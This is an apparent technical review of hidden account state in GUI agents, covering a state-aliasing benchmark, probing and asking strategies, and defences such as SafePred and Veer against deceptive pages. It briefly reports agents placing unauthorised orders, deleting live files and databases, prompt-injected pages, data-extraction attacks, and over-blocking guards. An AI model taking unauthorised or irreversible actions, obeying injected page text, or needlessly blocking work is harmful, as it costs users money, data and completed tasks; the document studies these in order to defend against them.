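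The paper tests world models, AI models that predict the next screen from the current one and a proposed action. An agent can use a world model to preview the results of a few possible clicks before picking one. With a good enough world model, an agent about to press "Checkout" would see a predicted order confirmation and could stop before placing the order.

### A definition of state aliasing

The definition uses four quantities at each step t:

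- S_t is the full state of the system, including everything the screen doesn't show.
- O_t is the observation, meaning what the screen shows.
- A_t is the action.
- H_t is the history, (O_0, A_0, O_1, …, A_{t−1}, O_t), which contains every observation and action so far.

The state and the action determine the next state, possibly with some randomness, and the state determines the screen:

S_{t+1} ∼ T(· | S_t, A_t) and O_t ∼ Ω(· | S_t)

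The hidden part of the state S_t can be large. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists application memory, files, network state and databases. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) adds scroll positions and half-finished text edits, and gives its agent the full history because single screenshots generally leave such things out. Both papers assume this, and neither measures how much is missing.

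Now let P_h^a be the probability distribution of the next observation when the agent takes action a after history h. Two histories h^A and h^B are aliased if they end on the same screen but some action has different results:

O_t(h^A) = O_t(h^B), but P^a_{h^A} ≠ P^a_{h^B} for at least one a

A product page may respond to scrolling in the same way whether one-click ordering is on or off, and respond differently only when somebody presses the order button.

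The definition covers only one step, so differences that don't appear on the next screen don't count. If two customers start a free trial and see the same confirmation page, there is no aliasing under the definition, even if only one of them has a stored card. The formula c = f(a, s) does distinguish the two accounts, because c includes next month's bill.

### The loss that a better model can't remove

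*The GUI Is Not the State* measures predictions by log loss. If a model gave probability p to what happened, its penalty is −log₂ p bits. The penalty is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for one half, and 3 bits for one eighth.

Suppose history A lies behind the page with probability π_A and history B with probability π_B. A model that sees only the page and the action has to make the same forecast, q, in both cases. Compared with a model that knows which history it is in, its extra loss is at least

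min_q [π_A D_KL(P_A ‖ q) + π_B D_KL(P_B ‖ q)] = JS_π(P_A, P_B)

D_KL(P ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra penalty for forecasting q when outcomes follow P. The right-hand side is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is positive whenever they differ and both histories can occur.

The best shared forecast is the weighted average of the two distributions, m = π_A P_A + π_B P_B. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) accordingly describes the divergence as the expected distance from each distribution to their average. *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017) gives a form that is easier to calculate:

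JS_π = H(m) − π_A H(P_A) − π_B H(P_B)

H is entropy, the average penalty that remains when the forecast is as good as possible.

Suppose that, among accounts whose product page looks the same, 30 per cent have one-click ordering on and 70 per cent have it off. Pressing the button always places the order if the setting is on and always opens a review page if it is off.

1. Anyone who knows the setting knows the result, so H(P_A) and H(P_B) are both zero.
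2. Without that knowledge, the best forecast is a 30 per cent chance of an order and a 70 per cent chance of a review page.
3. The unavoidable loss is therefore −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 = 0.52 + 0.36 = 0.88 bits.

This is also the largest divergence possible with a 30:70 split. *Multiscalarity in Socio-Spatial Segregation* (2025), which applies the same measure to segregation, shows that the divergence is greatest when the outcomes never overlap, and that this maximum equals the entropy of the weights.

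| Forecast that the press will place an order | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent, from a model that expects a review page | 2.00 bits |
| 50 per cent | 1.00 bit |
| 30 per cent, the best forecast from the page alone | 0.88 bits |
| 0 or 100 per cent, from a model that knows the setting | 0 bits |

More training could take a model from the first row of the table to the third, but it can't reach the fourth just by reading the page better.

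The loss is smaller when the outcomes are sometimes the same. If the shop showed a review page on 20 per cent of presses even with one-click ordering on, the divergence would fall to about 0.58 bits.

The unavoidable loss also falls when the dangerous setting is rare. With one account in twenty set to one-click ordering, it is only 0.29 bits. A press on one of those accounts still costs the customer just as much as before, because the bound measures how much information is missing, not how much money is at stake.

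A second result in the paper divides a model's loss into two parts. Let U be whatever the model receives in addition to the page and the action. Its loss, minus the loss of the best possible forecast from the full history, is

δ(U) + ε(U)

Here δ(U) is the loss from relevant information that is still missing, and ε(U) is the loss from the model's poor use of the information it has. Training can reduce ε, but reducing δ requires different input.

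### 800 pairs of identical screens

StateAliasBench, the paper's benchmark, consists of strict pairs. To make one, a program operates a real Android app in two ways that leave different hidden states, brings both runs to the same screen, and takes the same action in each. It keeps the pair only if the results differ in the way the hidden states imply. The benchmark contains 800 pairs from 25 templates, with 200 in each of four families.

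| Family | Templates | Example of the hidden difference | Shared action | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 9 | One version confirms a file move, the other cancels it | Search for the file's name | Found, or not found |
| Clipboard | 5 | Each version copies different text | Paste | Different text appears |
| Ordered lists | 5 | Each version queues the same songs in a different order | Open the queue | Different order |
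| Timers | 6 | Each version starts its timer at a different time | Wait, then open the notifications | Timer finished, or not |

The paper takes the true state from records on the device, not from screenshots. It also checks that every input to each world model, including the instructions and the action description, is identical in both versions of each of the 800 pairs. To rule out chance differences, it replays one pair from every template three times, with the same results in all 150 runs.

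The two world models, Code2World-8B and gWorld-8B, write the next screen as web code, which a browser then displays. The main score, PairCorrect, counts a pair only when the model predicts the right result for both versions.

| What the world model receives | Model | Files | Clipboard | Ordered lists | Timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page and action only | Code2World | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | gWorld | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
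| Raw history as well | Code2World | 2% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| | gWorld | 14% | 46% | 1.5% | 0% |
| True state as well | Code2World | 85% | 100% | 84% | 95% |
| | gWorld | 93% | 98% | 84.5% | 100% |
| State recovered from the history | Code2World | 80% | 85% | 71.5% | 81% |
| | gWorld | 84% | 84% | 68% | 86.5% |

The zeros follow from the design, so they are weak evidence about these two models in particular. Each pair has two different correct answers to the same input, so a model that always answers an input the same way can't get both right. A model that guessed at random would get both right at most a quarter of the time. The zeros do confirm that the pairs work as intended and that nothing in the input reveals the state.

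#### Why raw history helped so little

The history contains the evidence in every family, so in theory supplying all of it reduces δ to zero. The remaining failures must then come from ε, the models' use of the information. That is plausible, because *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (2026) trains its model, gWorld, to predict the next state from the current state and action alone, so a long list of earlier screens is unfamiliar input. For Code2World, supplying the full history even reduced the share of correct individual file predictions from 29 to 12 per cent.

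*The GUI Is Not the State* therefore trains a separate, smaller model to read the history and record the state in a fixed form, such as "timer active, 300 seconds left". Its input specifies which of the four families to look for. After training on 2,538 examples, it recovered the exact state in 88.63 per cent of cases. With its output, Code2World scored an average of 79.38 per cent across the four families, and gWorld scored 80.63 per cent.

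These averages, and the scores with the true state, overstate the world models' ability because fixed rules work out the result before the world model receives any input. If a timer has 300 seconds left and the wait is 360 seconds, the rules mark the timer as finished, and the world model is given the instruction to draw a "Time's up" notification. Its remaining task is mostly to draw that notification correctly.

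The paper tests how much this preparation matters, using recovered states for files and timers. Given only the state, the world models scored 0 to 12.5 per cent. Adding the result of the action raised the top score only to 14.5 per cent, and adding a description of the screen raised it to 40.5 per cent. Scores reached 78.5 to 88.5 per cent only when the rules rewrote the whole request in each model's usual format.

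A note in a shopping agent's instructions saying "one-click ordering: on" might have similarly little effect if the agent doesn't connect it with the button on the page. General-purpose agents would probably do better than these small models, which specialise in drawing screens, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

Mistakes about the state also lead to wrong predictions. The paper compares two versions of the state-reading model, each paired with Code2World. About 92 per cent of the final predictions were right on the 621 pairs where both versions recovered the state correctly, but none were right on the 73 pairs where both got it wrong.

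### Small gains on ordinary phone tasks

AndroidWorld is a benchmark of 116 everyday phone tasks, most of which don't depend on hidden state. *The GUI Is Not the State* tested two agents on it, one using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the other using a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Each agent worked alone, then with Code2World to rehearse its clicks, then with both Code2World and the recovered state.

| Agent | Alone | With Code2World | With the recovered state too |
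|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.03% (65 tasks) | 58.62% (68 tasks) | 60.34% (70 tasks) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.38% (48 tasks) | 44.83% (52 tasks) | 47.41% (55 tasks) |

The recovered state added two tasks for one agent and three for the other. The paper also presents these as relative gains of 66.4 and 74.8 per cent, which sound much larger because the baselines were only three and four tasks.

The paper reports that with the recovered state, the Qwen agent completed three more tasks and failed none that it had completed without it. If the state made no difference and each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all three would be gains one time in eight. So the result is encouraging but could easily be luck.

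The rescued tasks do fit the theory, since all three involved files. In one, the agent had to delete q2a8_fancy_banana.mp3. Without the recovered state, Code2World predicted a screen showing a similarly named file, q2a8_banana.mp3, and the agent kept scrolling until it ran out of steps. With the state, the agent searched for the exact name and deleted the right file.

### What carries over to accounts

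The bound applies to any page that hides a difference in results, so it covers a checkout as well as a clipboard. The percentages apply only to the benchmark, which contains no payments, roles or production databases. The paper limits its conclusions to the four families.

StateAliasBench also measures prediction, whereas an operator cares about decisions. Researchers working on robots and other learning systems have long studied the decision problem under the name perceptual aliasing. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, gives the example of a robot that leaves an office and arrives in one of two places that both look like a hall. It has to go a different way from each to reach the printer, so it can take a wrong turn if it doesn't know which hall it is in.

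Hidden account state doesn't always change what an agent should do. If a customer has asked it to buy a particular kettle at the listed price, pressing the order button may be right whether one-click ordering is on or off, so the agent doesn't need to predict the next screen. If the customer only asked for the delivered price, the same uncertainty can lead to an unwanted purchase. An agent that can't predict what a button will do can still avoid harm by not pressing it.

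*Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes two early ways to handle different states that look the same to an agent. Whitehead and Ballard's system (1991) learned to identify these ambiguous states and avoid them, while Chrisman's (1992) built a short-term memory to tell them apart. A shopping agent could follow Whitehead and Ballard by adding a kettle to the basket and avoiding any button that might order it immediately. Using memory works if the agent saw the event that made the states different.

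#### Settings older than the session

The recovery method in *The GUI Is Not the State* relies on memory, and every difference in its strict pairs arises within the history that the model reads. The paper tests long histories of up to 32 actions. An account setting, however, may date from months before the agent's first action. Amazon keeps its ordering preferences on a separate page, and according to Amazon's *Change Your Buy Now Settings*, each change there saves automatically. If a customer changes them on a phone in June, the history of a desktop session in October won't show it.

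If the whole session looks the same whether one-click ordering is on or off, the state-reading model receives the same input in both cases. It would then fail every such pair for the same reason that the page alone fails. If 30 per cent of these accounts have one-click ordering on, the unavoidable loss would still be 0.88 bits after reading the whole session. The agent would need information from outside the session's history, such as the result of a read-only probe.

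The paper's measure of missing information can be misleading here. It compares the best forecast from the page with the best forecast from the history. If the history covers only the current session, neither forecast can take the June setting into account, and the measure is zero. It is 0.88 bits only if the history goes back to the day the customer changed the setting. Anyone applying the measure to accounts should therefore report how far back the history goes.

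#### Strict pairs for payments and roles

A payment version of a strict pair could work like this, in a test copy of a shop:

1. Create two accounts with the same name, address, card and basket.
2. Open the ordering preferences in both. Turn one-click ordering on in account A, and leave it off in account B.
3. Go to the same product page in both, and check that everything the model receives is identical.
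4. Press the same order button.
5. Read the shop's order records. Account A should have a new order and account B should have none.

Amazon's older settings would have suited step 2. How-To Geek's *How to Turn Off Amazon 1 Click Ordering Everywhere* describes a control that turned off one-click ordering for one browser or all of them, so that everything except digital goods went through the normal cart. To test a setting that predates the session, the experimenters could change it on a phone and then start the agent in a new session on another device.

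Many shops might fail step 3. Amazon's original 1-Click design would have failed it, because only account A's page would have had the order section. The share of shops that pass would itself be useful to know, because it would show how often the page hides the setting.

For roles, the experimenters could use the woman whose colleague lends her control of his project while he is on leave. In one version he makes her an owner of a disposable project, and in the other she stays a viewer. Her agent opens the project and presses "Delete project", which shuts the project down if she is an owner and is refused if she is a viewer. Because the colleague changes her role from his own account, her session history can be identical in both versions. A product that hides the delete button from viewers, as the old version of GitLab seems to have done, wouldn't produce a strict pair.

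To measure decisions with these pairs, the experimenters would also have to give the agent a task. If the task is "find the delivered price", they could count the orders the agent places in account A. If the task is "buy this kettle", they could count how often it stops to ask an unnecessary question. An agent that never presses the button would do perfectly on the first task and fail the second.

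## How an agent can find out the account state before it acts

An agent that both answers questions about prices and makes purchases needs evidence about what an order button will do in the account it is using. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, argues that an agent should treat its beliefs about a system as hypotheses and try exploratory actions that take little effort before a consequential one. It uses the term "irreversibility blindness" for the mistake of treating a "Confirm Delete" button like a "Next" button.

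The table lists places where an agent can look, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Evidence | Example | What it reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account name | "Hello, Priya" in the corner | Who is probably signed in | Two accounts can share a name, and a name doesn't show a role |
| Masked card number | "Visa ending 4821" by the button | A stored card that the shop may charge | A shop may hold a card without showing it here |
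| "Test mode" banner | A strip across a payment dashboard | The dashboard is showing simulated payments | A program elsewhere may still be using the live key |
| Button wording | "Place order" or "Continue" | What the designer expected the button to do | Every account may get the same wording |
| Web address | "staging" in the host name | Which copy of the site is open | The test site may be connected to the live database |
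| Page structure | An empty card-number field | The shop is asking for a card | The agent's copy may be out of date |
| Session history | An earlier press opened a review page | How the account behaved then | The setting may have changed, or may differ for other goods |
| Settings page | A one-click switch | The current setting | The switch may cover only some purchases |
| Identity command | `gcloud auth list` | Which account later commands will use | It doesn't show what the account may do |
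| Dry run | `terraform plan -destroy` | What the real command would remove | Something may change before the real run |
| Question to the user | "This may place an order. Should I press it?" | What the user permits | The user may not know the account state |

### Cues on the page

Names, banners and card numbers cost nothing to check because they are already in the screenshot. Seeing a cue is often better evidence than not seeing one. Suppose that 30 per cent of a shop's accounts have one-click ordering on, and that a masked card number appears by the button for 80 per cent of those accounts and 10 per cent of the others. (These figures are invented.) If the agent sees a card number, the chance that one-click ordering is on rises to

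0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07) = 77 per cent

If it sees none, the chance falls to

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.63) = 9 per cent

An agent that took the missing card number as proof of safety would be wrong about one time in eleven.

Button wording is weak evidence of the account state because shops usually write one label for all their customers. Amazon's "Buy Now" can open a pop-up for a kettle but place the order immediately for an e-book. Addresses and file paths can also mislead. The script that deleted 48,218 live files followed paths that contained the test copy's name.

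### Page structure that is out of date

Many agents receive a screenshot and the page's structure as text, and the two can conflict. A settings page might first show its one-click switch as "off" and change it to "on" when the server replies. If the agent's software records the structure before the reply and takes the screenshot afterward, the agent gets "off" in the text and "on" in the picture.

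In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the screenshot or the page's recorded structure when the two disagree. They prepared 735 questions about real screens, each with a fixed set of answers, and counted what a person would see on the screen as correct. For 225 of the questions, they used unedited disagreements found on 38 live websites. In 42 of these cases, from 11 sites, a ticker, clock or counter had changed after the crawler recorded the structure. Four open-weight models gave the outdated value in 38 to 88 per cent of the 42 cases. The models could read the screens, since they answered 94 to 96 per cent of the questions about unedited websites correctly from the screenshot alone. Two people who saw both sources for a sample of 120 questions followed the wrong structure only about 3 per cent of the time.

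The error also affected clicks, and how often it did so depended on how the model specified them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed false structure 11 per cent of the time when it gave screen coordinates and 98 per cent of the time when it named the element by its text label. Switching to coordinates isn't a simple fix, because that format had the highest error rate, 43 per cent, when the two sources agreed.

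Zhang and colleagues gave three models short clicking tasks with false structure on the first screen and accurate structure on every later one. In tasks that needed at least two steps, models that followed the false structure at the start rarely recovered, failing 97 to 100 per cent of the time.

Telling a model to trust the screenshot helped when it only had to answer questions. In cases where GPT-5.4 could read the screen correctly, the instruction cut how often it followed the structure instead from 51 per cent to 5 per cent. A similar instruction barely changed what four open-weight models clicked. What worked better was a separate check that cropped the image around the chosen element, tested whether the crop showed the right thing, and searched the rest of the screen if it didn't. In the tests with edited text, this cut the error rate from 96–100 per cent to 56–75 per cent, which is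 still far too high for payments.

The 42 cases are a small sample, and the models that produced the range of 38 to 88 per cent are small by current standards, so newer commercial agents may do better. But size alone may not be enough, since Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter model followed the outdated text in 76 per cent of cases, twice the rate of its older 7-billion-parameter model. As a sensible precaution, an agent can let a settings page finish loading, read the switch from both sources, and treat a disagreement as "unknown".

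### Session history and read-only probes

An agent can use the session history it already has to predict what a click will do. If it pressed "Buy now" for a toaster ten minutes ago and got a review page, it will probably get one for a kettle too. *The GUI Is Not the State* showed that a model can recover hidden state from the history, but only when the history contains the event that set the state. A review page for a toaster also doesn't predict what will happen with an e-book on Amazon.

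An agent can look up the current account settings without changing them, however old they are. Before pressing "Buy now", it can open the ordering preferences. Before deleting a project on Google Cloud, it can run `gcloud auth list`, which marks the active account, and then check which permissions that account has on the project. On Kubernetes, `kubectl config current-context` prints the name of the selected context, a saved entry that determines which cluster and login later commands will use. That name may differ from the cluster's name, so the agent may also have to look up the entry. Before running Terraform's "destroy" command, the agent can run `terraform plan -destroy`, which lists what the command would remove. In Grigorev's case, that list should have included the live website.

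A probe reveals only what it tests for. At PocketOS, a check that the token belonged to the right company would have passed, because the problem was how much the token could do. Likewise, a dry run of the script that followed the junctions would probably have printed paths that looked like copies.

Some commands that look like harmless checks can do damage, as Prisma's comparison command did to the database on Supabase. Before an agent uses a command as a check, it needs to know that the command is read-only with the specific options and addresses it will supply.

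Probing also takes steps that the agent could spend on the task. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) proves that probing only when the agent reports low confidence, which would save steps, can't catch wrong beliefs that the agent holds confidently. For example, an agent that is sure "Buy now" opens a review page would never check. An operator can avoid this gap by requiring a probe before certain kinds of action, such as payments and deletions, regardless of the confidence the agent reports.

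The opposite mistake is to keep checking after the answer is clear. In one game in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), a model could pay to inspect any of 14 options before choosing one. The untrained model inspected all 14, at a cost of 134, and ended with a net loss of 40.71. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, at a cost of 27, chose the same option and ended with a net gain of 66.29.

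### State that changes between the check and the click

A probe shows the account state at one moment, and that state may change before the agent clicks. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) distinguishes four ways a change on the screen can make an otherwise sensible action fail. The shopping examples here are illustrations.

| Failure | What happens | Shopping example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The evidence disappears before the agent sees it | A notice that one-click ordering is on fades between two screenshots |
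| Stale | The agent uses an old observation when it has a newer one | It relies on the settings page it read before the user changed the switch |
| Invalidated | The action is right when the agent commits to it and wrong when it arrives | A banner loads and pushes "Buy now" to where "Add to basket" was |
| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | The agent presses "Cancel order" after the shop has dispatched the kettle |

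To measure the effect, Chen and Wang ran the same tasks under different timing rules. In "Replay", the agent saw the screen change, but its response stayed valid while it decided. In "Live", the change could make the response wrong. One agent succeeded in 96 per cent of trials in Replay and 29 per cent in Live, although it received the same observations at the same times.

In a test similar to the third row of the table, a banner moved the target button two seconds after the page appeared. Clicks aimed at the button's original position failed in all 100 trials, while software that updated the position just before clicking succeeded in all 100. Running the whole model again could make results worse. When the target was a balloon moving slowly across the screen, the original click always hit, but a second model call took so long that the new click always missed.

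Updating the position of a click doesn't help when the right action has changed. Chen and Wang found that when a trading signal reversed from one instruction to the other in a test, the agent needed to make a new decision. The same is true when an agent reads "one-click: off" and later learns that the user has turned the setting on.

These tests use fast-moving screens, but most people rarely change their payment settings. For an ordinary purchase, a page that is still loading is probably a greater danger than a setting that changes in the few seconds after a probe. Even so, the agent should probe just before the click rather than at the start of a long task. An even safer design has the system check the state as part of the action, as Prisma 8 does when it compares a database's version marker before a migration.

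### When to click, probe or ask

Suppose the user wants only the total price of the kettle, and the agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that "Buy now" will charge the card at once. An unwanted charge counts as a loss of 100, including the trouble of reversing it. Interrupting the user to ask counts as a loss of 5, and opening the settings page as a loss of 1. The agent gets the right answer from that page 95 per cent of the time, whether the setting is on or off. All these figures are illustrative.

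The agent could probe and then ask only if the setting appears to be on. It will get an "on" reading with probability

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32

The dangerous case is an "off" reading when the setting is on, which has probability 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Click at once | 0.3 × 100 | 30 |
| Ask at once | 5 | 5 |
| Probe, and ask only if the reading is "on" | 1 + 0.32 × 5 + 0.015 × 100 | 4.1 |

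*Value of Information* (2026) gives a general rule for deciding whether a question is worth asking, based on decision theory from the 1960s:

net value = E[V(b′)] − V(b) − c

V(b) is the value of the best choice given the agent's current beliefs b, E[V(b′)] is the average value of the best choice after the agent hears the answer, and c is the cost of asking. The same rule applies to a probe. The probe lowers the expected cost of the best choice from 5 to 3.1, so it is worth 1.9, or 0.9 after subtracting its own cost of 1.

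Now suppose an unwanted charge counts as a loss of 1,000. After an "off" reading, the chance that one-click ordering is on is 0.015 / 0.68, or about 2.2 per cent, so the expected loss from acting without asking is about 22. That is more than the loss from asking, so the agent should ask whichever reading it gets. It should therefore skip the probe and ask at once.

| Cost of an unwanted charge | Cheapest choice in this example |
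|---|---|
| Below about 9 | Click |
| About 9 to 160 | Probe, and ask if the reading is "on" |
| Above 160 | Ask at once |

A rule such as "ask if the chance of a charge is above 10 per cent" doesn't account for these differences in cost. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly shows that, for agents that offer help unprompted, a fixed probability threshold isn't guaranteed to be the best rule when other features of the action vary.

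Cues that the agent can see without probing can help it choose between probing and asking. In the earlier example, seeing a masked card number raised the chance of one-click ordering to 77 per cent. With a loss of 100, the expected loss from probing would be about 8.6, so the agent should ask. Without a card number, the chance was 9 per cent and the expected loss from probing would be about 2.1. These figures assume that the probe is equally accurate in both cases.

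The kind of error also matters, because a false "off" can cost 100, while a false "on" leads only to an unnecessary question. Suppose a more cautious probe missed an active setting just 1 per cent of the time but gave a false "on" 20 per cent of the time. It would be right less often, about 86 per cent of the time, but the expected cost would fall from 4.1 to 3.5. An agent should therefore treat an unclear settings page as "on".

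An agent can sometimes find out the account state by clicking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes the value of acting and then being corrected, which disappears when the action is final. If a shop always showed a review page, the agent could press "Buy now", read the total and go back, but one-click ordering makes the click final.

Nobody knows these probabilities accurately, and an agent may estimate them badly. The calculation is more useful to an operator writing a rule than to an agent deciding quickly. It suggests probing when a mistake would do little or moderate harm and a good settings page exists, and asking immediately when a mistake would do severe harm.

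### What the user's answer adds

An agent can use a probe to learn what a click will do, but the probe doesn't give it permission to click. In *Proactive Service Agents*, the agent keeps a separate record of what the user has authorised, and only a verified act of giving or withdrawing consent can change that record. An agent that finds one-click ordering switched on knows that the button places an order, but it can't tell from that setting whether the user wants to buy the item.

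The agent should ask the user to approve the possible purchase rather than ask, "Is one-click ordering on in your account?" For example, it could say, "This button may order the kettle for £34 without another page. Should I press it?" The user can then decide without having to recall a setting they may have chosen years ago.

Asking the user helps little if the question states the wrong total, as it would have in the egg order, or if the user doesn't know the answer, as may have been the case with the Amazon engineer's role. For roles and credentials, it makes sense for the agent to probe first and include the result in the question.

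### Predicting the consequences with SafePred

Some defences check each proposed action before the agent carries it out. In *SAFEPRED*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that gives a language model the interface state, the task, recent steps, the agent's plan and a set of written safety policies. The model predicts the action's immediate effect on the screen and its longer-term effect on the task, then lists any policies the action would break. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent gets an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

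In one of their examples, an agent changes a computer's main Python version to get a project running. The project may work at once, but other software that needs the old version can break later. A check for immediate danger alone could miss this.

On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, SafePred raised the share of runs that followed the safety policies from 87 to 99 per cent and the share that completed the task from 22 to 35 per cent. On WASP, which puts hostile instructions on web pages, SafePred raised policy compliance from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent and task completion from 63.1 to 97.6 per cent. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and a language model scored policy compliance.

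SafePred did much worse when Yang and colleagues adapted it for their tests of deceptive pages. In one scenario, where the shop added an unwanted donation to the basket, the unprotected agent ended up with the donation in 37 of 45 cases and the agent with SafePred in 39. One likely reason is that SafePred tells the agent to reconsider its action, but clicking "Checkout" was correct once the donation had been removed from the basket. The policies may also have contained nothing about donations. Chen and colleagues found from their own failures that the method depends on the model's reasoning and the quality of the policies. Yang and colleagues are rivals of SafePred's developers, who might have set it up differently for this test.

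SafePred also can't reliably foresee a charge that depends on an account setting if that setting doesn't appear in the interface state or recent steps it predicts from. When Chen and colleagues ran SafePred with weaker models, those models often classed reasonable exploration as high risk, so such a guard might stop an agent from opening the payment settings to check.

### Changing the state first with Veer

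Veer, the defence that Yang and colleagues released in September 2026, can change the page or account before letting the agent continue. It works in these steps:

1. It extracts from the user's request what the user has authorised. Nothing on a web page can add to this.
2. It predicts the consequence of the agent's next action and classes it as authorised, unauthorised or uncertain.
3. If the case is uncertain, it looks for more evidence, with at most two attempts for each unresolved question. If it remains uncertain, it doesn't release the action.
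4. If the consequence is unauthorised, it identifies the responsible state, the state that should replace it, and anything the task needs it to preserve.
5. It plans the full series of changes before making any of them.
6. It makes each change and checks that the page shows the expected result. If it doesn't, Veer makes a new plan.
7. It returns control to the agent, which decides again from the corrected page.

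In one test, the user asked for a laptop's description, and the agent was about to accept cookies that the task didn't require. Veer opened the cookie options, found that this hadn't declined the cookies, and made a new plan to decline them. The agent then found the description. A check that only confirmed the click had worked would have stopped at the options menu.

TrickyArena has 88 cases with one deceptive element and 68 with two to four. WebDecept has 315 shopping cases. The table compares the unprotected agent with four of the seven defences tested. Each cell gives the percentage of cases with an unwanted outcome, followed by the percentage in which the agent completed the task without one.

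| Defence | TrickyArena, one element | TrickyArena, several | WebDecept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 / 60.2 | 54.4 / 38.2 | 37.5 / 28.6 |
| ICP, a standing warning in the instructions | 17.0 / 69.3 | 50.0 / 39.7 | 26.7 / 31.7 |
| VIGIL, which audits actions and returns rejected ones | 15.9 / 59.1 | 39.7 / 38.2 | 9.5 / 5.4 |
| SafePred | 28.4 / 63.6 | 55.9 / 36.8 | 38.1 / 38.7 |
| Veer | 4.5 / 85.2 | 14.7 / 67.6 | 0.3 / 41.0 |

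A defence can look safe because it stops the agent from completing tasks. VIGIL greatly reduced unwanted outcomes on WebDecept, but the agent completed only 10.2 per cent of its tasks.

On WebDecept, the agent completed 129 tasks with Veer and 150 without a defence, but 60 of those 150 included the unwanted outcome and none of the 129 did, so the loss is smaller than it looks. The whole drop comes from 90 cases in which the shop sent the agent down a false path or changed the price, and for which the benchmark specifies no safe way to finish. The agent completed 37 of these without a defence, always with the unwanted outcome, and none with Veer. In the other 225 cases, Veer raised completion from 50.2 to 57.3 per cent. Stopping at a changed price is safe, but a real customer might accept the new price if the agent asked.

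Changing the state matters more than detecting the problem. When Yang and colleagues made Veer block bad actions without correcting anything, task completion on the single-element cases fell from 86.4 to 51.1 per cent, and unwanted outcomes rose from 4.5 to 11.4 per cent. Removing Veer's record of earlier pages had a smaller effect, with completed tasks falling from 76 to 71 out of 88 and unwanted outcomes rising from four to five.

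#### What carries over to account settings

A one-click setting that the customer chose for convenience can also result in an order that the customer didn't authorise in the request, even though the setting isn't deceptive like the pages in these benchmarks.

The first step of Veer should carry over well. "What would this kettle cost with delivery?" is a request for information and doesn't authorise a purchase, whatever the account settings are. The closest test of the later steps is a group of six cases with complicated settings in a health app. Veer avoided the unwanted outcome in all six, while the unprotected agent and all six rival defences produced it every time. The sample is small, but it suggests that Veer can correct settings when they are visible.

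Veer has much less evidence when a setting leaves no trace on the page, a case that Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude. If Veer recognised that the result of pressing "Buy now" was uncertain, it could in principle check the settings page. But if it wrongly predicted a review page, it would have no reason to check. Their tests don't measure how often Veer would recognise this uncertainty in an ordinary account.

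### Checks that expose data or change settings

A settings page usually contains more than the setting the agent needs. The page with the one-click switch might also show the customer's home address, phone number and part of a card number. If the agent takes a screenshot, all of this goes to the company that runs the model. The information also stays in the agent's conversation, where an attacker could later try to extract it through a hostile page, as in Trail of Bits' attacks.

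The agent can limit the exposure by reading only the switch's line in the page outline. If it needs to know which database a program uses, a small script can print the address from the `.env` file without the password. The operator may have to write that script in advance, because an agent that opens the file to find the address also reads the password.

Checking the account state can also change it. On a page that saves changes automatically, such as Amazon's ordering preferences, a stray click takes effect at once. On some services, a user who types a password to let the agent see a protected page may also unlock other sensitive actions for the next few minutes or hours.

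An agent might also try to make a button safe by changing the setting behind it. Turning off one-click ordering to read the kettle's price would prevent an accidental order, but the customer might use that feature every week. Veer preserves only what it identifies as relevant to the current task, and its procedure has no step for restoring an account setting afterwards. An agent that planned to turn the setting back on could also crash before doing so.

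Removing an unrequested warranty from a basket affects only that order, so the agent can reasonably do it without asking. A payment setting affects later orders and sometimes other devices, so the agent should change it only if the user agrees. For the kettle, the agent may not need to change the setting, because many shops show the price including delivery in the basket.

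## Should operators limit what the agent's account can do?

An operator who doesn't want to depend on the agent's own checks can change the account before the agent starts. Suppose an agent that was asked only for the price of a £34 kettle presses "Buy now". If the operator has signed the agent out, turned off one-click ordering or removed the saved card, the click opens another page instead of placing an order. If the account pays with a card capped at £20, the bank refuses the payment, but a £50 cap would let it through.

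The click is the same mistake every time. In the notation c = f(a, s), the operator has left a alone and chosen s.

### What each limit leaves open

| Limit | What it prevents | What the agent can still do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | Actions in accounts the user has open | Read public pages, fill in forms, buy as a guest if it has card details | No member prices, saved addresses or order history |
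| Separate browser profile | Use of the logins and cards in the user's main profile | Use any login or card that someone adds to the new profile | A fresh sign-in at each site |
| One-click ordering off | An order from a single press | Order with the saved card in two presses | An extra page on the customer's own orders |
| Saved cards removed | Charges to cards the shop holds | Spend store credit or points, or use a card saved in the browser | Typing the card each time; subscriptions may lapse |
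| Capped card or account | Losses above the cap | Waste money up to the cap, and again when the cap renews | Refusals of larger purchases the user wants |
| Read-only role | Changes and deletions | Read private data and pass it on | A person has to make every change |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of the access after it expires | Anything the role allows until then | Renewals, and long tasks that stop halfway |
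| Separate accounts for production | Damage to live data from a test account | Damage the test copy | More accounts to manage, and live faults that are harder to investigate |

Logged-out mode doesn't stop every purchase, because many shops sell to guests. In Guardio's test, Comet used a card saved in the browser to buy a watch from a fake Walmart site that had no accounts.

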